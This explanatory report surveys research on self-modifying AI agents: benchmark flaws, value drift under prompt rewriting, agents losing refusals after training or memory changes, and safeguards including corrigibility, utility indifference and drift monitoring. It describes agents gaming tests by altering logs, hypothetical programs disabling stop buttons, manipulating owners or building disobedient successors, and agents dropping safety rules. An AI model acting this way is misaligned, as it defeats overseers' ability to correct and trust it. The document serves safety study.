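Much of the evidence for these systems comes from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder covered OpenAI's audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

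If the model remembers some of the solutions, the reported gains are still more reliable than the scores themselves, because the first and last agents in a run use the same model and both can benefit. Memory alone therefore can't explain a rise from 20% to 50%, but it could explain part of it if better tools make it easier for the model to find the right file and apply a fix it has seen before. Gains can also come from faulty tests. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, an agent can gain points by guessing what the test expects, and the loop will keep edits that make the agent better at guessing.

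The strongest evidence of a real improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore the SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot, since Polyglot is less likely to be in the models' training data. Comparisons between systems are much weaker, because they differ in their models and in the tasks they used:

| System | Final score | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | Up to 200 | About 3.5 points |
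| SICA | 53% | 50 | About 7 points |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 60 | About 6 points |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 60 | About 5 points |

The first three scores are too close to rank, even without the problems in the benchmark. The fourth is clearly higher, but a newer model could account for that.

### What a test can protect

The Darwin Gödel Machine tested new agents directly for the ability to edit code. Nearly half had lost it, and the system discarded them, so every agent in its archive could still edit code. A property that no test measures lasts only if edits happen to leave it alone or if it helps the agent score well.

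Suppose the look-up program produces ten variants in each round and keeps the one with the highest score. The variants are equally good, except that one has lost the rule "ask before using a password". Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rule's chances depend on how losing it affects the score:

| Effect of losing the rule on the true score | Chance that the winner lacks the rule | Chance that the rule survives ten rounds |
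|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | 2% | 86% |
| No effect | 10% | 35% |
| 2 points higher | 34% | 2% |

If the rule has no effect on the score, it disappears as often as it would if the program chose variants at random. It is more likely to disappear if it lowers the score, because variants without it do better on the test. Many safeguards would lower the score, since asking permission, checking an account or limiting the number of pages all take time, and SICA's formula would deduct points for that time.

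An archive of older versions offers only limited protection. A person who notices that the rule is gone can trace when it was lost and go back to a version that still has it. But nothing in the loop favors those versions, because losing the rule doesn't lower the score.

A property can also get worse while a score that covers it improves. One hyperagent run modified an existing mathematics grader and raised its overall accuracy from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions, but its success rate on fully correct ones fell by 6 points, from about 92%. That may be a good trade for most uses, but if the owner cared most about never marking down a correct proof, the higher overall accuracy would hide a change for the worse.

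Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, so that each agent is tested before it edits the next one. The effect depends on how the loop uses the results. Suppose SICA's formula gained a safety term with a weight of 0.1, the password rule added 12 seconds to the average task, and one test task in twenty involved a password. Dropping the rule would lose 0.1 × 1/20 = 0.005 through the safety term and gain 0.25 × 12/300 = 0.01 through the time saved, so the agent's score would rise. If the loop instead discarded every agent that failed a safety test, no saving of time could make up for a failure. In the terms of the Amsterdam design model, the weighted term makes safety a preference, while discarding agents that fail makes it a hard requirement.

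Even a strict test of this kind covers only the situations it contains. If an agent passes 60 independent password tasks without a mistake, its owner can be 95% confident only that it would misuse a password in fewer than about 5% of similar tasks. A variant can also pass by removing the evidence the test depends on, as the agent with the altered logs did.

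## Do language-model agents keep their values when they rewrite themselves?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar agents edit their own code to score higher on benchmarks, which mostly measure skill. Stroganov gave language models no benchmark and let them decide how to change their own system prompts, which changes to keep and when to stop. Words for values such as honesty mostly survived in the prompts, even after 100 rewrites. Other researchers tested how agents behave after changing their memory, weights or instructions, and many of those agents became less safe. These results are compatible, because an agent can keep describing itself as honest while its behavior gets worse.

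### Six models and an empty prompt

Stroganov ran six models under three instructions. The first set no goal and left the model free to do nothing. The second asked it to make itself happier, and the third asked it to make itself better, by its own definition of "better". Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54. Every run began with an empty prompt and allowed up to 20 rewrites. The table gives the number of runs in which the model chose to stop and the share of its drafts that it rejected.

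| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 4% |

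The model mattered more than the instruction. Claude Opus usually stopped within three rewrites, whatever the instruction. Models that rejected more of their own drafts tended to stop sooner, although Gemini rejected many and rarely stopped. Grok's three "better" runs hit a technical limit after 18 or 19 rewrites, so it isn't clear whether they would have ended on their own.

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's "better" runs by hand to see whether it would stop on its own beyond the limit of 20. After 101 rewrites, it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long for most of the run, but its wording kept changing. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". GPT-4o described this as a significant improvement. Grok made a similar claim after adding only the words "health literacy" to its prompt.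 Even rewrites this small matter, because each one could remove a rule that no test checks.

### What happened to the value words

To compare values, Stroganov had a language model split the first and final prompts of each run into short statements and name the value in each. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. So did helpfulness, except with GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. No model wrote a prompt that favoured deception, manipulation or seeking power.

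This stability is weaker than it sounds. Six of the Claude runs stopped after a single rewrite, so their first and final prompts were the same. Stroganov also searched every version for groups of words related to honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one group disappeared from one version to the next.

An agent can drop a word from its prompt without losing the value, though. In one run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt didn't mention helpfulness, but when the model compared it with a 50-word version, it found no loss of capability.

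A prompt can also keep value words such as "honest" while its purpose changes. Under the "better" instruction, 99% of prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% under "happier". Many of the "happier" prompts described the model's own contentment instead of a person to help. The instruction had asked for something like this, so the change wasn't unapproved drift, but someone who only counted value words would have missed it.

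The value words probably come from training. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values with no system prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers, although the differences were small. Rewriting the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that drops a word like "honesty" is fairly likely to write it again later.

Training is much less likely to restore a rule that matters to only one owner. If the look-up program lost its rule "ask before using a password", a general tendency towards honesty might not bring it back. Every run in the experiment began with an empty prompt, so the agents had no such rule to lose. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent would keep instructions that someone else had given it.

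### Were the rewrites improvements?

Stroganov also checked whether the changes improved the models' answers, using 76 comparisons from the "better" runs. For each comparison, a model took a question it had used to test a rewrite and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and a preference counted only if both judgements agreed. Gemini was no longer available for this check.

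| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from the old prompt. Claude Opus did best, but five of its seven wins came from comparing its first prompt with no prompt. Across the models, a first self-written prompt beat having none in only nine of 16 comparisons and lost in five.

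The models also seemed not to account for noise in their tests. They wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions, and none mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. This left them vulnerable to the errors that Hu and Tang measured in agents that make selections based on small tests.

The 20 ties for GPT-4o could mean that its rewrites made no difference, but a judge that tended to choose whichever answer came first would produce the same result. The audit also compares each prompt only with the next one, so it could miss a slow change. If a model refused 99% of harmful requests at first and each rewrite lowered that figure by half a percentage point, nobody would notice one such drop in a small test, but after 100 rewrites the model would refuse only 49%.

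The audit provides even less evidence about values, because the judge chose the answer that better served the request and most of the questions were mild. Of GPT-4o's own test questions, 78% were routine requests, 4% were ethical dilemmas and none involved a crisis. Stroganov acknowledges that the study has no external standard, that three runs per condition is a small sample, and that providers may add hidden instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

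### Stated values and behaviour

Several studies suggest that value words predict behaviour poorly, which would make them a poor measure of drift. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that people and language models report in questionnaires with the actions they choose in realistic scenarios, and finds that they correspond only weakly in both groups. Models also did somewhat worse when told to act as someone who holds a certain value than when asked which action best reflects it. A system prompt that tells a model what it values is similar to the role-playing instruction, so a model may understand a value in its prompt and still fail to act on it.

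Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers doesn't seem to close the gap between its stated values and its actual responses. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the gap grew slightly when models reasoned this way, from 0.169 to 0.179 on the paper's scale.

A model's description of itself may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses models' accounts of what they would do to predict their measured behaviour. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, with a score of 0.35. The paper concludes that models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but lack an accurate picture of themselves. If so, the honesty and curiosity in a self-written prompt may partly reflect how AI assistants usually describe themselves.

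*MicroVerse* (2026) follows simulated characters that can revise a profile of their values, goals and moral boundaries. It explicitly limits its measure of "identity drift" to the written text. In a pilot, 27 of the 111 boundaries that the characters added concerned self-deception, but an agent that adds a rule against deceiving itself may not follow it.

In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original self-description did not restore its original behaviour. The original description emphasised careful reasoning and uncertainty. The experimenter replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. The memories still pushed the agent towards decisive answers, and comparing only the original and final descriptions would not have revealed this drift.

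Text that specifies actions can still be useful evidence of what an agent will do. An instruction to retrieve an administrator's password, for example, is much better evidence than a statement that the agent values privacy. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) estimates changes in a "data-seeking" trait from edits to agents' skill files, which contain instructions for particular tasks. Its method correctly classified the direction of the change in 91.2% of 68 pairs of files.

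### Changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour directly. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have unintended harmful results. They studied four ways this can happen: training that changes the model's weights, memories of past tasks, tools that the agent makes or finds, and changes to its workflow (the order and arrangement of its steps).

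The table shows how often systems refused requests to write malicious code, before and after they changed.

| Route | What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on tasks it had invented | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | A 14-billion-parameter version of the same system | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies over three rounds of tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% |
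| Workflow | A search procedure revised an agent's steps over 20 rounds | 36.3% | 5.6% |

These declines are large, but a lost refusal doesn't always lead to a harmful result. The share of cases in which the agent with saved strategies wrote working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Results also depended on the test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests covering many subjects, the smaller coding model's share of safe answers fell only from 70.5% to 63.5%.

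The workflow result illustrates how a harmless-looking change can cause damage. The revised workflow generated three answers and chose the best, which is a reasonable way to write better programs. For a malicious request, though, the selection step could pick a detailed, working attack over a simple imitation of one.

Shao and colleagues tested agents that can make their own tools. The agents completed a harmless task, during which they could make a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the eight models handled the risky task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents had to notice malicious code hidden in popular software projects. The best model refused to turn these projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. Both results are serious failures, but neither shows that the agents became less safe, because the tests didn't compare them with earlier versions.

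Safety fell gradually over 200 steps of training, but in one simulated customer service agent it collapsed suddenly. Safety had been stable until the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 it was offering them inappropriately. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen, but not how common it is.

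Shao and colleagues partly reversed the decline by telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Do harmless memories make agents less safe?

A long list of memories could affect an agent just by making its prompt longer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. In the first set of experiments, unsafe behaviour increased in all 21 combinations of seven models and three safety benchmarks.

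They then replaced the memories with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful web tasks in BrowserART, a safety benchmark for browser agents.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
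| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length had little effect, so most of the increase must come from what the memories contained. They came from completed tasks and showed the agent how to act but not when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also found that retrieving more memories at once made the agent less safe. In a household simulation, unsafe behaviour rose early and never returned to its original level.

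Not all of this increase reflects weaker caution. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, better formatting was the main cause in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. The memory had helped the agent produce a valid command where it had previously failed. In these cases, the agent's earlier response was harmless because the agent couldn't give a working command, not because it refused to do something dangerous.

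Experience with refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also led agents to refuse harmless ones, so just adding examples of good behaviour to their memory doesn't restore the original balance.

The same process can preserve behavior that was already unsafe. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes agents that succeed at a task in an unsafe way and save the method as a reusable skill. The look-up program could do this if it used a password without asking, got the right answer, and saved the steps for later questions.

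### Agents that edit their own instructions

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest behavioural counterpart to Stroganov's experiment. It tests personal assistants that can change their standing instructions, their handling of memory, or their tools and skills. Each of the 48 test sequences has five tasks in which the agent can update itself, followed by five safety tests with updates switched off. An otherwise identical agent that never updates itself attempts the same tests.

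In one example, an assistant adds a rule to its instructions in response to feedback on a task. The rule is useful for that task but too broad. Later, the assistant discloses access information that the recipient doesn't need, while an assistant without the rule keeps it private. This is rule drift, since nobody changed the assistant's purpose or told it to ignore privacy.

Das and colleagues tested three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Agents that updated themselves usually completed more tasks, but with every model and every kind of update they also had safety failures that the unchanged agents avoided. The comparison is good evidence that the updates can cause failures. It can't show how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers started with safety tests that the unchanged agent passed, then revised the tasks up to five times to find ones that the updated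 agent failed. A language model also made the judgements about safety and cause.

### Simulated figures in *Agent Drift*

Using a simulation of 847 workflows, *Agent Drift* reports that drift reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and raises human interventions from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Its estimates of how common drift is and how well three remedies work come from the same simulation, so none of these figures were measured on running agents.

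The paper's observation windows of up to 18 months are simulated, according to its methods section. This is easy to miss because the limitations section mentions them alongside "our data" from financial services. Statistical significance doesn't make the results stronger evidence about real agents, since a simulation can reliably reproduce whatever its designer assumed.

The more useful part of *Agent Drift* is its proposed stability index, which combines 12 measures, including which tools an agent chooses, how consistently it reasons and how often a person has to overrule it. Researchers could apply many of these measures to running agents. But a stable agent may be consistently unsafe, so they would also need to measure whether its behaviour is acceptable.

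### Why the findings differ

Part of the difference comes from what the agents changed. In Stroganov's experiment the weights stayed fixed, so the agents kept the effects of the training that seems to supply words like honesty. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models changed their weights, while their memory agents kept theirs but added examples that pushed the model towards completing tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the assistants in *SEABench* edited only their instructions and still became less safe.

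The studies also defined success differently. Stroganov's models had no outside reward, so they gained nothing by removing a statement about honesty. The agents in the behavioural studies learned from completed tasks, test results or user ratings, which can favour unsafe shortcuts. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that models initially followed their safety training but moved away from it when breaking the rules repeatedly earned high rewards. Chen and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which selection ignores a safety constraint or a case where a useful update fails, and so keeps the update. They add that usefulness and safety don't necessarily conflict.

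The studies also measured different things. Stroganov recorded what models wrote about their values, while Shao, Zhao and Das and their colleagues recorded what agents did. An agent in any of the behavioural studies might still have written "honesty" and "care" if asked to describe itself.

A direct test would measure both in the same agent. Researchers could give GPT-4o the first and 101st prompts from Stroganov's long run and compare its responses to the same harmful requests under each. Stroganov proposes a similar comparison, using standard tests of capability and safety, as future work. Testing whether an owner's rules also survive would require a first prompt that contains some, such as asking before using a password, and test situations where breaking them helps to finish the task.

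## Which parts should stay fixed, and who should approve changes?

An agent can't lose a rule that it has no way to edit, so the owner of the look-up program could lock its rule sheet, its score and its updater. But locking them would also preserve any mistakes in them. If the score turns out to reward answers that are hard to check, for example, a locked score will keep rewarding them.

Whether locking the goal is worthwhile depends on how likely the original goal is to be wrong and how often later edits would damage it. Suppose the original score has a 10% chance of containing a mistake. A lock keeps that chance at 10%. Without a lock, suppose the owner fixes any original mistake at once, but each rewrite has a 1% chance of damaging the score without anyone noticing. The chance of a wrong score then passes 10% at the eleventh rewrite, so the lock is worse for the first ten rewrites and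 better after that.

The owner can avoid part of this dilemma by allowing people, but not the program, to change the score. Ordinary file permissions are enough if the program can't bypass them. A more capable agent might be able to, and it could have a reason to try, because a correction to its goal usually counts as a loss under its current goal.

### Agents that accept correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

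- It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as an off switch, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

The last requirement rules out a program that obeys its owner but writes a successor that doesn't.

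Programmers might try to get this behaviour by subtracting points for deception. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They object that the agent would keep its original reason to deceive and gain a reason to look for ways of influencing people that don't match the definition of deception. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search never succeeds.

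Making the agent unsure of its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose its goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and it has to find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off.

Soares and colleagues simplify the problem to an agent with a single stop button. Suppose the look-up program earns 10 points for a normal day's work and 1 point for stopping when its owner presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. Leaving the button alone is worth 5.5 points on average. Disabling it takes time that would have earned 1 point, but cuts the chance of a press to 1%, so it is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92 points. The program therefore disables the button. If stopping earned 20 points instead, the program would have a reason to get the owner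 to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI guarded with explosives and a person ready to detonate them. The AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to an explosion, so that it has no reason to prevent one.

Soares and colleagues apply a version of this idea to the stop button:

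U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press and action a] − E[U_S, given a press and action a]

U_N scores ordinary work and U_S scores shutting down. The agent takes action a before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The correction f(a) adjusts the score after a press so that the agent's average total is the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

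| Action | Score without a press | Score after a press, uncorrected | Correction | Score after a press, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 points however likely a press is, and disabling it is worth only 9. The program also still obeys the button. The correction depends only on what the program did before the press, so after the press the program scores best by shutting down.

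However, the program has no reason to build a successor that obeys the button. Suppose the code for obeying it slows the successor slightly, so an obedient successor would earn 9.99 points from ordinary work and a disobedient one 10. Suppose also that U_S gives −1,000 points if the successor keeps running after a press. The correction for the disobedient successor is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which cancels the entire penalty. The program's expected score is 10 points with the disobedient successor and 9.99 with the obedient one, so it leaves the code out.

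Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent won't give up even a little ordinary utility to make its successors obey the button, no matter how heavily U_S penalises disobedience. Their example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. This is a serious failure for a self-modifying agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* counts a solution as successful only if the AI wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself. A different version by Armstrong avoids this failure, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it can take bad gambles.

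The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose U_N gives 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 5 points on average. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average of U_N when there is no press is 10. The correction raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though it has no effect on the coin.

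The example with the arm and the coin is harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues suggest that this fault may be fixable if the agent considers what its actions would cause, rather than what is likely given that nobody presses the button. They leave the details to later work.

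They expect the successor problem to be harder. The agent is supposed to behave exactly like an ordinary maximiser of U_N until someone presses the button, but preserving the button in a successor usually lowers U_N. Someone has to decide how much U_N the agent should be willing to give up. If it is willing to give up any amount, it might use most of its resources checking again and again that it can still shut down. Shutting down is also hard to define for an agent in the middle of a job, since stopping heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

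Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that no solution existed. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its off-button, it would press the button instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent could manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. The proposal is a way to limit the damage from an agent that escapes, but it doesn't explain how to correct an agent's goal while keeping the agent working.

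### Four safeguards and one rewrite

Until someone solves these problems, owners have to rely on safeguards that the agent can't change. Suppose the look-up program's updater proposes a rewrite that adds a script for reading scanned timetables, which raises the score on the saved questions from 14 out of 20 to 15. The script also fills in saved passwords without asking, and the rewrite cuts the updater's test from 20 questions to five. The updater's description of the rewrite mentions only the timetables.

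| Safeguard | What it protects | Effect on this rewrite | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator | The test and the standard for passing it | Keeps all twenty questions, but accepts the password change | The test goes out of date |
| Protected rules | Rules that someone has listed | Blocks the use of passwords without permission | The owner has to foresee each rule and revise it by hand |
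| Stored versions | The ability to undo an edit | Accepts everything, but allows a return later | Harm comes first, and going back can lose good edits |
| Approval by a person | Anything the person notices | Stops the rewrite if the owner reads the code | Time and attention |

To keep the evaluator fixed, the owner could store the questions and the code that accepts edits on a separate computer. Wang and colleagues' two-gate rule needs this kind of protection, and the main Hyperagents experiments also kept the tests out of the agents' reach. But none of the twenty questions involves a password, so the evaluator has no basis for rejecting that part of the rewrite. One extra correct answer out of twenty could also easily be luck. And when the railway changes its timetable, an evaluator with last year's answers will score programs higher for giving last year's times. Somebody has to update the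 answers, and could introduce mistakes while doing so.

Locking the file that contains the rule "ask before using a password" isn't enough to protect the rule, because the new script could use a password without reading the file. The owner could keep the passwords in a separate program that releases one only after the owner clicks "yes". The rule would then hold no matter how much breaking it would raise the score. However, the owner has to click even when a login is harmless, and the method protects only the rules that somebody thought to include. The web-page analyser lost its 50-page limit because nobody had listed it.

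Stored versions help only after somebody has noticed a mistake. If the rewrite becomes version 12 and the owner discovers the password problem at version 40, going back to version 11 throws away 28 later edits, unless the owner can remove the bad one separately. Going back also can't retrieve a password that the program has already sent to the wrong site. A stored version should include the agent's notes as well as its prompt, because newer memories can remain after an older prompt is restored, as in the *Layered Mutability* experiment.

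A person can notice a problem that no test or list covers, as long as they see the actual change. An owner who reads only the updater's description would approve the rewrite. Reading the code takes longer, and at five minutes per edit, 100 edits a day would take more than eight hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as Claude generates more code. Some approval is also moving to software. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 its coding assistant, Claude Code, would by default use a classifier to approve most actions for many subscribers instead of asking them each time.

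The look-up program's owner would do best to combine these safeguards. The separate computer could test every edit and store every version, and the password program could enforce its one rule. The owner could then read every edit that changes the score, the updater or the program's permissions, plus a random sample of the others. The proposed rewrite would reach the owner because it changes the updater, but an edit that dropped an unlisted page limit would reach the owner only if it were in the sample. The program can't change any of these safeguards, but the owner can correct a bad test or rule.

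### Measuring drift with SAHOO

If people can't read every edit, software could monitor the agent and alert them when it has changed too much. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines a Goal Drift Index, constraint checks, and an estimate of the risk that the next round will undo earlier gains. They ran it on one language model, Qwen3-8B, with 63 tasks each in programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

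For each task, the model could revise its answer for up to 20 rounds, each time using a prompt built from an evaluation of the previous answer. Sahoo and colleagues call the result of each round an improved model, but they describe no change to the model's weights, so the experiment is closer to repeatedly editing an answer than to an agent rewriting its own rules.

The index compares the current answer with the first one:

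GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

- Semantic drift is the distance in meaning between the two answers, calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- Distributional drift is how far recent answers as a group have moved from the baseline, also calculated from embeddings.
- Structural drift is the change in features such as length, number of lines and use of lists or code blocks.
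- Lexical drift is the change in how often each word appears.

If the four values, in the formula's order, are 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, the index is 0.076 + 0.087 + 0.105 + 0.048, or about 0.32. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, the threshold used for all three kinds of task. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the threshold using a small set of trial runs in which people labelled whether the answers had drifted substantially.

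The constraint checks are separate from the index. They include checks for invalid syntax and forbidden imports in code, and for invented facts and overconfidence in answers. The constraint score is the fraction of checks passed, and the next prompt lists any failures for the model to fix. The process stops immediately only if the score is zero, so taken literally, an answer that fails four out of five checks can still lead to another round.

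To estimate the risk of losing earlier gains, the system fits a straight line to the quality scores so far and predicts the next one. It then uses the past variation in scores to estimate the probability that the next answer will be much worse than the best so far. The process also stops if this probability is high.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Relative gain | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
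|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. The truthfulness tasks had all the violations and the highest average index, which fits the idea that the index detects harm. But three averages are very little evidence, and the gap between 0.320 and 0.354 is small compared with the standard deviation between tasks, which is about 0.12. The average for truthfulness was also well below the threshold, so the constraint checks revealed a problem that the average index did not. A better test would compare the index with the violations answer by answer, but the paper doesn't report one.

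The index measures change, whether harmful or not. Suppose the look-up program correctly answers that the last train leaves at 23:10, then changes its answer to 23:40. The owner misses the train, but the index hardly moves, because only one digit has changed. If the program instead replaces a wrong one-line answer with a correct and detailed timetable, the four values might be 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 0.6. The index would then be about 0.48, and the process would stop because of an improvement. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that if the starting behaviour is bad, the index measures distance from bad behaviour.

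The experiment can't show how much the safeguards helped, because it includes no run without them. Sahoo and colleagues say that unmonitored self-improvement would probably drift more, but they didn't measure this. Some of their figures also conflict. They report the share of tasks that converged, meaning that quality stopped changing, as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of tasks in the trial runs as both 6 and 18.

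The paper's ratio of quality gained to drift has a similar problem. For truthfulness, the average gain of 0.026 divided by the average index of 0.354 is about 0.07, but the paper reports 0.599. Calculating the ratio for each task and then averaging could give a different number, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the results are weak support for relying on the system.

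For deployment, Sahoo and colleagues recommend keeping a log and a stored version of every round, giving people an external way to stop the process, and having people review the logs every 10 to 20 rounds. When the stakes are high, they suggest that a person could review each round before the next begins. With reviews only every 10 to 20 rounds, a rule that no check covers could disappear in the first round, and nobody would notice until the next review.

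### People and AI-built successors

AI companies face the same choice when they use their models to help build the next ones, and people there no longer approve every step. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how much of this work its model Claude does and how the company oversees it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. Software checks every action by the agents before it happens and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set research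 priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These are the companies' own figures, and they suggest that people mostly approve directions and releases, while software screens individual actions. The evaluation organisation METR has since examined Anthropic from outside and found that it is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most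 of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.
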